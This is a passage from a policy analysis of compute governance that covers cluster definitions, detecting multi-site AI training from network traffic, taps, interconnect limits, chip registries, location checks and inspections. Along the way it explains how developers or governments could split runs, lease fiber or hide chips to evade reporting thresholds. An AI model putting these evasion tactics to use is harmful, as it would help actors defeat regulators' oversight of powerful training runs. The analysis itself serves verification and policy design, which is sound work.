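Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 percent utilization requires a cluster with a peak speed of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 29,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. The order's cluster threshold was about 3.5 times as high, so an owner with 50,000 H100s could train a reportable model in about two months without having a reportable cluster. A cluster threshold that matched the EU's model threshold would be about 2,900 H100s.

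Model rules also have a weakness, because a regulator cannot see from outside how many operations were used to train a model and must rely on the developer's figures unless it knows about the hardware. Rahman argues that developers could make such rules ineffective by hiding their chips. A register of clusters lets the regulator check those figures, since the registered chips can complete only a limited number of operations in a given time.

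The law should also state that the total includes the operations of every replica that contributed to the final weights. Otherwise, a developer using DiLoCo could argue that each of eight sites trained its own model and used only an eighth of the total.

The US federal proposals of 2026 seem to focus on models and their developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a June draft that applies mainly to developers of powerful frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October the investor David Sacks criticized a bill written by Anthropic that treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He said it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley. Neither article mentions a definition of a cluster, although the bills may contain one.

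### Wording for several sites

A definition along these lines would cover all four test cases:

> A cluster is any group of AI chips whose combined processing performance or memory exceeds the stated limit, if the chips:
>
> (a) are on the same campus and under common control; or
>
> (b) have contributed to training the same model in the past 12 months, or are planned to do so in the next six months, wherever they are and whoever owns them.

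The building and the campus qualify under (a). The two regions and the islands qualify under (b) once the developer plans a joint run. The law would still have to define "campus" and "common control". A campus could be defined as buildings within a set distance of each other, and common control should include rented chips and affiliated companies. The developer should have to report under (b), because a cloud company may not know that its customer is also using chips elsewhere.

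This wording has no minimum link speed, so an owner cannot avoid the rule by dividing a connection into slower links or delaying an upgrade. Owners would instead report link speed among other details. The draft treaty already requires states to keep a register of each cluster's location, chips and connections and update it every 90 days. A national register that also listed the total capacity between sites would show which sites could train a model together synchronously.

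Part (b) is much harder to check than (a). An inspector can count the chips on a campus, but needs training records, network data or someone who knows about the run to find out whether distant sites worked on the same model. A developer that hid a joint run would be breaking the law, but the definition alone would not help anyone find the run.

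## Using traffic between sites as evidence of training

The definition at the end of the last section counts distant sites as one cluster if they train the same model. An overseer can look for evidence of this in how much data the links between the sites could carry, how much they do carry and when, and what the data contains.

### Who can see what

The operator of the sites can see all of this. A telecom company that leases out dark fiber knows the route and the number of strands, but it can't measure the traffic because it has no equipment on them. If it sells a wavelength instead, it knows the capacity but not necessarily how full the link is, because an optical transceiver transmits constantly and fills any gaps with idle signals. Only a carrier that forwards the customer's packets can easily count them.

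Operators normally encrypt data before it leaves a site, as Meta does between regions. Encryption hides the contents from a carrier but not the amount or timing of the traffic.

| Observer | Physical capacity | Volume and timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carrier leasing dark fiber | Route and number of strands | No | No |
| Carrier forwarding packets | Capacity sold | Yes | Normally encrypted |
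| Regulator with access | Site plans, contracts and equipment | Yes, from counters, logs or taps | Only with the operator's help |
| Outside observer | Construction, permits and announcements | No | No |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods partly by whether they need the suspected party's permission. Intelligence agencies may act without permission and might learn more than other outsiders. To measure traffic on a private link, anyone else needs the operator's consent or a legal power to demand access.

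### Fiber and optics as physical evidence

The largest links are easy to notice. Even the smallest of Meta's connections between regions needs hundreds of fiber pairs, so building it requires construction permits, trenches and an order for about 40,000 long-range transceivers.

Synchronous training of the 400-billion-parameter example needs far less. A 10 Tb/s link takes 13 ports of 800 Gb/s at each end and uses a fifth of one fiber pair's capacity. If the developer leases dark fiber on an existing route, nobody has to dig. An order for 26 transceivers would not stand out, because telecom companies buy the same parts. Low-communication training over a 10 Gb/s link needs no special equipment.

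Outsiders can detect only the largest links between sites. This physical evidence identifies sites that could train together, but it does not show that a joint run took place.

An inspector can use the same evidence to rule out some kinds of training. A site that can send out no more than 10 Gb/s can't usefully take part in synchronous training of the example model, although low-communication training would still be possible.

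### What training looks like on a link

In the synchronous example, each site sends the other 800 GB every 20 seconds, an average of 320 Gb/s. On a 10 Tb/s link, the traffic comes in bursts. If the sites start sending gradients before they finish computing, each step produces 16 bursts of 50 GB, one for each pipeline stage, over about 3.3 seconds. The link then carries almost no training traffic for nearly 17 seconds.

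This pattern is distinctive because the two directions carry equal amounts of traffic, the amount is the same at every step, and the bursts repeat for weeks. An overseer has to measure often enough to see individual bursts. A five-minute average covers 15 steps and shows only a steady 320 Gb/s, while readings every second or two would show them.

The volume also gives a rough idea of the model's size. With two sites, 800 GB per exchange implies 400 billion parameters at two bytes per gradient, or 200 billion at four. An overseer who knows how many chips the run uses can also estimate the training compute. If the pattern lasted 100 days on 4,096 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the run would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

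Low-communication training leaves much less evidence in the traffic between sites. With rounds of 100 steps, plain DiLoCo exchanges data about every 33 minutes, and the streaming version with four-bit values averages less than 1 Gb/s. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods often cut synchronization by a factor of up to 500, which would bring the example down to 0.64 Gb/s even without compression.

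The table compares these patterns with other traffic. The copying and backup rows are illustrations, not measurements.

| Traffic between two sites | Average rate in each direction used | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training, exchanging gradients | 320 Gb/s | 800 GB both ways every 20 seconds |
| Synchronous training, split pipeline | 170 Gb/s | Small, equal transfers both ways through most of each step |
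| DiLoCo | 3.2 Gb/s | 800 GB both ways about every 33 minutes |
| Streaming DiLoCo, four-bit values | 0.8 Gb/s | 8 GB both ways every 80 seconds |
| Copying one petabyte of data in eight hours | 280 Gb/s | Steady, one way |
| Backing up 50 TB in eight hours | 14 Gb/s | Once a night, one way |
| Answering users' questions on 2,048 GPUs | 0.01 to 7 Gb/s | Rises and falls with demand |

The range in the last row comes from two sets of assumptions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count only the tokens, at 17 bits each. By their figures, 2,048 GPUs need about 11 Mb/s. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that a chatbot sends each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of formatting. For the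 same number of GPUs, that comes to 6.6 Gb/s, eight times the traffic of the streaming DiLoCo run.

### False positives

An average traffic rate is weak evidence of training by itself, because copying a large dataset overnight uses nearly as much bandwidth as the synchronous run, and answering users can use more than low-communication training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the computing and bandwidth profile of each node in a low-communication run as indistinguishable from non-AI work.

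That description is reasonable for the volume of bandwidth used, although the exchanges may still be regular. It is doubtful for computing, because the chips carry out ordinary training steps between exchanges. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from GPU readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. This evidence doesn't depend on how much the sites communicate.

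Checking the timing and direction of traffic rules out many false positives, but not all. Sending a finished 400-billion-parameter model to another site moves 800 GB, as much as one gradient exchange, but the transfer goes one way and need not repeat. A scientific simulation running on two supercomputers is harder to rule out because it may exchange equal amounts of data at regular intervals, as training does.

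Reinforcement learning is harder to classify from its traffic. If one site updates the weights and sends them every ten minutes to another site that generates answers, the link carries about 11 Gb/s one way and a little text in return. This looks like replication, even though both sites are helping to train the same model.

Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms if few links carried training. Nobody appears to have published error rates for traffic between sites, but Rahman and Tajdari's rates for GPUs illustrate the problem. Their classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. At those rates, an overseer checking 1,000 links, ten of which carried training, would get about 40 alerts, about 30 of them false. An alert would therefore justify asking the operator for an explanation but wouldn't prove a violation.

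### Checking logs against a declared run

The overseer can start from what a cooperative operator says it is doing. Suppose the operator declares a run like the synchronous example. In a day without interruptions, the run should complete 4,320 steps and send about 3.5 petabytes (PB) in each direction. If the routers' counters show 5 PB, the operator should be able to account for the other 1.5 PB, perhaps as backups or a second job. If they show 0.9 PB, the run may have stopped for most of the day, or the software may be compressing the gradients to four bits. Job logs and failure records can distinguish between the two.

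More detailed logs can show which GPUs are working together. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that Huawei's cloud business uses to diagnose slow training. Its customers rent GPUs but don't disclose how they set up their jobs, so the system works from *flow records*. These list the sender, receiver, size, start time and duration of each transfer, but not its contents. The system analyzes them in three stages:

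1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. Each resulting group is one job.
2. It uses the gaps between transfers to find the boundaries between training steps. If all the transfers between two GPUs within a step are the same size, it labels them as pipeline traffic. If the sizes vary, it labels them as gradient traffic. It then corrects inconsistent labels: if GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same gradient group.
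3. It treats the end of each burst of gradient traffic as the end of a step and reconstructs a timeline for every GPU.

The system used one minute of records to find 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed these with the teams running them. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled every pair of communicating GPUs correctly, compared with 96 percent without the correction in the second stage. Its timeline for another 1,024-GPU job differed from the job's own records by less than 0.3 percent.

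These results are strong evidence that traffic reveals the structure of a training job, but they don't show that traffic can be used to distinguish training from other work. The researchers tested the system on a cluster used for training, and its first stage would group any GPUs that exchanged data, whatever they were doing. The test also took place inside one platform, where the records identified individual machines.

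The same approach could work between sites if the records still identified each GPU. In the synchronous example, each GPU sends about 390 MB per step to its counterpart at the other site, so the first stage would group the two sites into one job. If the overseer could see only an encrypted stream between two routers, it would know the total traffic but not which GPUs were communicating. A one-minute record would cover three synchronous steps, but on a fast link it would have only about a 3 percent chance of including a plain DiLoCo exchange. Seeing that exchange repeat would take hours of records.

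Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the collection of cloud providers' existing records, including network use, as deployable now. The same paper reports that classifiers using power, network and chip data have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative settings, but are less accurate when a run is split among providers. Each provider has records of only its own part of the run, so a regulator would have to combine the records.

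Scher and Thiergart propose improving such classifiers by giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code. The inspectors would record the signature of a workload they had confirmed, then check that later activity stayed close to it. A new type of workload would require another visit. Traffic monitoring of any kind is weak against an operator determined to hide a run.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, operators can add taps to existing data centers. A tap gives the overseer a record that the operator did not write, unlike the operator's own logs.

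*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats taps as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Taps on the connections between individual chips would show the most but would be very difficult to add, because those connections carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary designs. Taps on servers or switches are easier to build but show less. They also produce so much data that one tap, at 100 GB/s, would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds.

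Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for every link that leaves a data center. It would avoid giving the overseer any confidential data:

1. The device sits just inside the gateway where the operator decrypts incoming traffic and encrypts outgoing traffic, so it can read both.
2. It computes a *hash* of each group of packets, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
3. It sends only the hashes to the overseer. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
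4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The overseer later picks hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and compares the results.

The overseer does not need to check much of the traffic. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, an overseer who checked 3,200 at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

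The proposal is mainly for traffic between a data center and its users, and training traffic would be more demanding. The synchronous example sends about 50 times as much data per GPU as Cankaya and colleagues assume for a chatbot, and each site would have to store about 350 PB of outgoing data over 100 days. The streaming DiLoCo run would produce only 0.9 PB, which is easier to store but harder to recognize as training by its volume.

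Checking one site's contribution to a synchronous step by repeating the computation would take about 11 GPU-hours. A DiLoCo exchange reflects 100 steps, so checking it would take about 1,100 GPU-hours unless the operator had also saved weights from partway through the round. The repeated results may not match the originals exactly, because small differences in hardware and in the order of additions change the last digits. Baker and colleagues report that, in some training experiments, this variation was small compared with the signs of false reporting.

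Nobody has yet demonstrated the device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while the synchronous example averages 320 Gb/s. They say other researchers have built similar packet-processing equipment for 100 Gb/s links, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. A 10 Tb/s link would need the capacity of a hundred such units.

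Data captured by taps inside a cluster would also have to be checked to confirm that the cluster ran only the code its operator declared, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about verification in general. It finds that many agreements would not require speculative technology, though it expects some of these to need major investment in new infrastructure.

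### Limiting the links

An operator could also show that its chips are not taking part in a larger training run by accepting a limit on their connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing GPUs into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only 1 Mb/s in each direction to anything outside. They chose the limit by comparing three rates for Llama 3.1:

| Activity | Rate per group of 128 GPUs |
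|---|---|
| Answering questions | 85 KB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Low-communication training | 13,100 KB/s |
| Synchronous training | 131,000,000 KB/s |

The third row is for training in which the groups exchange data a hundredth as often as in synchronous training and compress it a hundredfold. At the proposed limit, this training would take about 100 times as long. Loading the model into a group would take 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need a faster connection, perhaps every 48 hours. The limit would also interfere with generating images and video.

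The gap between the first and third rows depends on how the GPUs send their answers. At Cankaya and colleagues' rate of 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, a group would need about 540 KB/s for the tokens alone, over four times the limit. With 200 bytes of formatting per token, the group would need 51,000 KB/s, more than low-communication training needs. The limit would therefore have to be higher for faster chips, and equipment outside the group would have to add the formatting.

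The size of the group matters just as much. If a regulator applied the same allowance per GPU to a whole facility, a site with 100,000 GPUs could send about 780 Mb/s, almost exactly what the 400-billion-parameter model needs for streaming DiLoCo with four-bit values. Traffic from answering questions grows with the number of GPUs, but the size of a gradient exchange doesn't, so a limit on the links leaving a large facility separates the two less well than a limit on each small group.

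Scher and Thiergart rate the mechanism as highly feasible within two years. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a prototype that was easy to set up and withstood the researchers' efforts to train through it with DiLoCo. The researchers consider the approach promising, but they found several major drawbacks and acknowledge that the prototype was unrealistic in various ways.

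## Overseeing training that is not in one place

Logs and network taps can show what a site is doing only after an overseer has found it. Governments can use satellite and thermal images, electricity records, inspections and registers of large clusters to look for sites, but all of these methods work best when the chips are in one place. If a developer splits a run between sites, how well they work depends mainly on how many chips remain at each site.

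### What location-based methods still catch

Suppose a run uses 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could complete about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, which is above both the EU's and California's model thresholds. The developer could put the chips on two campuses with 50,000 each, at ten medium sites with 10,000 each, or at 100 small sites with 1,000 each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that each chip needs about one kilowatt, so each site would draw 50, 10 or 1 MW, respectively.

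**Satellite and thermal images.** Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the clearest sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. A 10 MW site usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A group of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Infrared cameras detect the heat directly, but smaller sites emit less of it.

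Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10 MW on a test of software that classifies satellite images. The software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

**Electricity records.** Data centers draw power at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but that load could also come from a paper mill or one of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. There are roughly 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so a 1 MW site is much harder to pick out. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based methods misclassify other work as AI training.

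**Inspections and registers.** Inspectors can count chips at a site of any size, but they need to know where the sites are. Visiting every data center would waste most of their time, because AI accounted for less than 20 percent of data center power use in the 2024 figures that Scher and Thiergart cite. A register of clusters can provide the addresses, but only for sites above its threshold whose owners report them.

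| Method | Two campuses, 50,000 chips each | Ten sites, 10,000 each | 100 sites, 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Finds both | Finds most, unless the owner hides them | Finds few |
| Electricity records | Both loads stand out | Visible, but similar to some factories and crypto mines | Hard to tell from ordinary businesses |
| Inspections | Two visits cover the run | Ten visits cover the run | Practical only with a list of sites |
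| Cluster register | Lists both if the threshold is below 50,000 chips | Lists all ten if it is below 10,000 | Lists all 100 if it is below 1,000 |

None of these methods can establish that two visible campuses are training the same model, which takes the records or traffic evidence described earlier.

Splitting one of today's largest training runs across several sites would not easily hide it. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has about 769,000 H100-equivalents. A developer who spread that many over ten sites would have about 77,000 at each, and would need at least 77 sites to keep each below 10,000. An owner who tries to conceal a site could hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

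The problem gets harder if a rule is meant to prevent a particular capability. Scher and Thiergart use estimates that each year the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three and the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6. At those rates, a capability that took 100 MW to train would take about 4 MW two years later. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. They think it could be used to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses against capabilities that will later spread.

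### The debate over distributed training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, published by Kryś, Sharma and Egan in 2025, separates two situations that policy discussions often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organization coordinates chips at several sites. In *decentralized* training, many people contribute chips and no central organization is in charge.

Both could make it easier to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, a tactic Kryś, Sharma and Egan call *compute structuring*. Decentralized training also makes a run harder to stop. A government can order a company to shut down a distributed run, however many sites it uses, but a fully decentralized run would have no operator to receive the order. If some machines left, the others could reorganize and continue. No training system was this decentralized in 2025, and Covenant-72B, the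 largest internet run described earlier, still had organizers and a validator.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect export controls on chips to remain relevant and the largest companies to stay ahead. Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but a developer still needs as many of them. The three also see benefits in decentralized training, which could let people contribute private data without handing it over and could make AI development less concentrated.

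The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even counting all their sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share records of large customers. The article adds that each data center would still be too big to keep secret, and that connecting many smaller ones would require conspicuous fiber construction.

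The argument about ownership is more convincing than the one about fiber because it does not depend on where a company puts its chips. The last section showed that a developer can lease enough fiber on existing routes, which weakens the fiber argument.

The two sides also have different opponents in mind. Tracking purchases works well for companies that buy chips openly. Scher and Thiergart consider governments that might spend billions of dollars to secretly violate a treaty. Their example is a training run with 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Such a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than using a single site.

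Since 2025, low-communication training has been used to train larger models, but Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth as much computing as the largest known run, and companies have kept building bigger campuses. The evidence so far therefore supports Heim and Pilz on frontier pretraining by known companies, but gives more reason for concern about smaller runs and secret ones. Rahman concluded in May 2026 that developers could, at extra cost, avoid registration thresholds based only on computing power, and that memory thresholds, chip registries and whistleblowing would narrow this gap.

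Reinforcement learning could also affect oversight. Transformer warned that it needs fewer exchanges between chips than pretraining does, so companies could spread it over smaller sites with less fiber. Developers have published little about how much of this work they already divide between sites.

Ansari thinks that if distributed training continues to scale, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Ansari also discusses Mueller's more skeptical view that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. This objection is strongest if ordinary computers can do the work. For now, frontier training depends on specialized chips from a few manufacturers, and most of the remedies below rely on that.

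### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six verification methods, including the network taps described in the last section. They call the methods layers because one can catch a violation that another misses.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Current chips may be too easy to tamper with |
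| Network taps | Devices copy traffic for comparison with declared work | The most revealing taps require redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Overseers compare readings with declared work | Readings give only an approximate total |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Employees may lie convincingly |
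| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people can reveal undeclared sites. Taps and sensors have to be installed at known sites, so Baker and colleagues combine them with methods for tracking chips or disabling servers that operate without approval. Chips could also enforce the approval requirement themselves, but making them resistant to tampering is still a major technical problem.

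Satellite images and searches for hidden sites are only supplements in this scheme, partly because developers can spread training over many small clusters. These methods can still make a violation riskier. For example, a government that built an underwater data center to avoid satellites might need help from one of the few companies that have built one, and the company's employees could report the project.

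A violator will exploit the weakest part of a verification system. If overseers monitor every declared site closely but cannot find undeclared ones, the violator will use undeclared sites.

### Remedies and their costs

The table shows how ready the main remedies for multi-site training are, mostly using ratings from Ansari and from Scher and Thiergart. These ratings assume different opponents, so a method that is ready for domestic regulation may not be secure enough for a treaty between rival states.

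| Remedy | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up computing by owner or run | Reporting possible now; independent checks need research | Sensors and trusted computers to check the reports |
| Reporting by model | Already law in the EU and California | Staff to collect and check developers' figures |
| Duties on cloud companies | Usage records already exist; identity checks possible soon | Administration and loss of customer privacy |
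| Chip registry | Possible within about a year | Tracing millions of existing chips |
| Location checks | Software versions possible soon; secure hardware at least two years away | Under $1 million for the servers, but possibly new chips |
| Limits on chip-to-chip communication | External limits possible soon; limits built into chips speculative | Restrictions on legitimate work |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready | Rewards, protection and regular contact with staff |
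| Coordinated inspections | Ready | Many trained inspectors and access to sensitive sites |

### Counting by owner, run and model

To count a company's chips across all locations, a government has to know who owns them. Public data suggests that chips' owners are easier to identify than the data centers that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had identified the data centers for only 15 percent of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large data centers, so a government could probably locate more.

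The next step is to check what the chips did. In *compute accounting*, an owner lists its jobs and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the owner can account for 95 percent of them, 12 million remain. At 40 percent of peak speed, H100s could complete 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in those hours, which is more than the EU's threshold. Accounting for 95 percent is therefore not enough to rule out another run of that size.

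Power sensors and similar devices may not be precise enough to close that gap. Baker and colleagues consider them most suitable for rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. They also point out that a violator could split undeclared work between known and hidden sites, so they suggest looking in each category for violations half as large as the rule's limit.

Reporting training totals by model works wherever the chips are, but it depends on developers' own figures. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check them. A model's total can also leave out relevant training. If a developer trains a large model and then uses its answers to train a smaller one, the smaller model's total may be below the threshold. The rule should specify whether the larger model's training counts toward that total.

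### Duties on cloud companies

Cloud companies already keep usage records for billing. A *know-your-customer* rule would also require them to find out who controls the customer and what the chips are for. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without needing to see the customer's code or data.

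Cloud companies can warn that a customer is nearing a compute threshold, but for multi-site training this works only if someone combines the totals. Suppose a developer splits a run equally among five companies, and each company sends a warning when its customer reaches half the threshold. If the run is twice the threshold, each company handles only 40 percent of the threshold and none sends a warning. With a shared total, the warning would come when the run was a quarter complete.

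Sharing does not cover chips that the developer owns, or rents from companies outside the scheme. Baker and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could make cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations. These companies and governments would probably notice a violation before an international body did, so their silence could be evidence that they were involved.

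### Chip registries and location checks

A registry gives each chip an identity at the factory and records its owner and location until the chip is destroyed. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so new chips are relatively easy to track. Inspectors can visit a random sample of chips to check that they are where the registry lists them.

This method works equally well for large and small sites, because inspectors track each chip separately. But a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily steal enough in transit. A registry also has to find chips that companies bought before it existed. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of these could remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, ten times as many as the example run uses.

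Chips can also help prove where they are:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of the round trip.
4. Servers in other places do the same, which narrows the area.

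A reply after four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of the server. A delay can make the chip appear farther away but not closer. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracts it can make another device reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect the key from a capable government. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for such a system.

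The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling AI chips to China, would require some form of location verification. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

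In mid-November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defense legislation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security measures for chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries. The quoted requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would not help a regulator add up the chips at a developer's domestic sites.

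Location checks also do not reveal what a chip is doing. If all 100 small sites were in permitted places, every chip could pass while taking part in an unreported run. The checks are more useful with a registry, which would show how many chips each owner had across all its sites.

### Limits on communication between chips

Hardware could allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Ansari describes a proposal to limit each chip to less than 1 GB/s outside its group. Whether this would prevent multi-site training depends on how large the groups are. In the earlier example with 2,048 GPUs at each of two sites, each GPU sends about 390 MB to the other site every 20 seconds. Sending that much at 1 GB/s takes about 0.4 seconds. If each site were one approved group, the limit would barely slow synchronous training.

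The limit Scher and Thiergart propose, described in the last section, is about a million times lower per chip, low enough to severely slow even low-communication training. A regulator therefore has to choose the group size and the speed limit together, and revise them as training methods improve.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that hardware to enforce such rules securely would take one to three years to introduce if secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures were added to existing chips or servers. New chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones.

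### Whistleblowers and coordinated inspections

Employees may know that several sites are training one model even when no outside measurement could show it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially see some of what their employer has told the overseer, so they can recognize false statements. Regular meetings in person would give them a chance to speak up, and anonymous reporting and financial rewards would reduce the personal risk of doing so.

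Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Each small site needs fewer employees than a large campus, but people still have to build, supply and maintain every site. The number of witnesses could fall as AI takes over more of the research and engineering. A developer could also tell only a few trusted people that the sites are training a model together.

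Inspectors who visit several sites at the same time can check that chip counts match the registry and that the sites' training logs agree on when they exchanged data and which version of the model they were using. Simultaneous visits also prevent an owner from moving chips to a site just before its inspection. Inspectors have to give short notice, because an owner with enough warning could move chips away from all the inspected sites. Rehman, who has no legal background, criticizes the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced.

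Inspectors could visit two campuses or ten medium sites at the same time. With 100 small sites, they would probably have to choose a sample. If five of the sites had falsified their records and inspectors could recognize this on a visit, they would have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the five by checking 20 sites at random. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 45 visits. Both figures assume that the inspectors' list includes every site.
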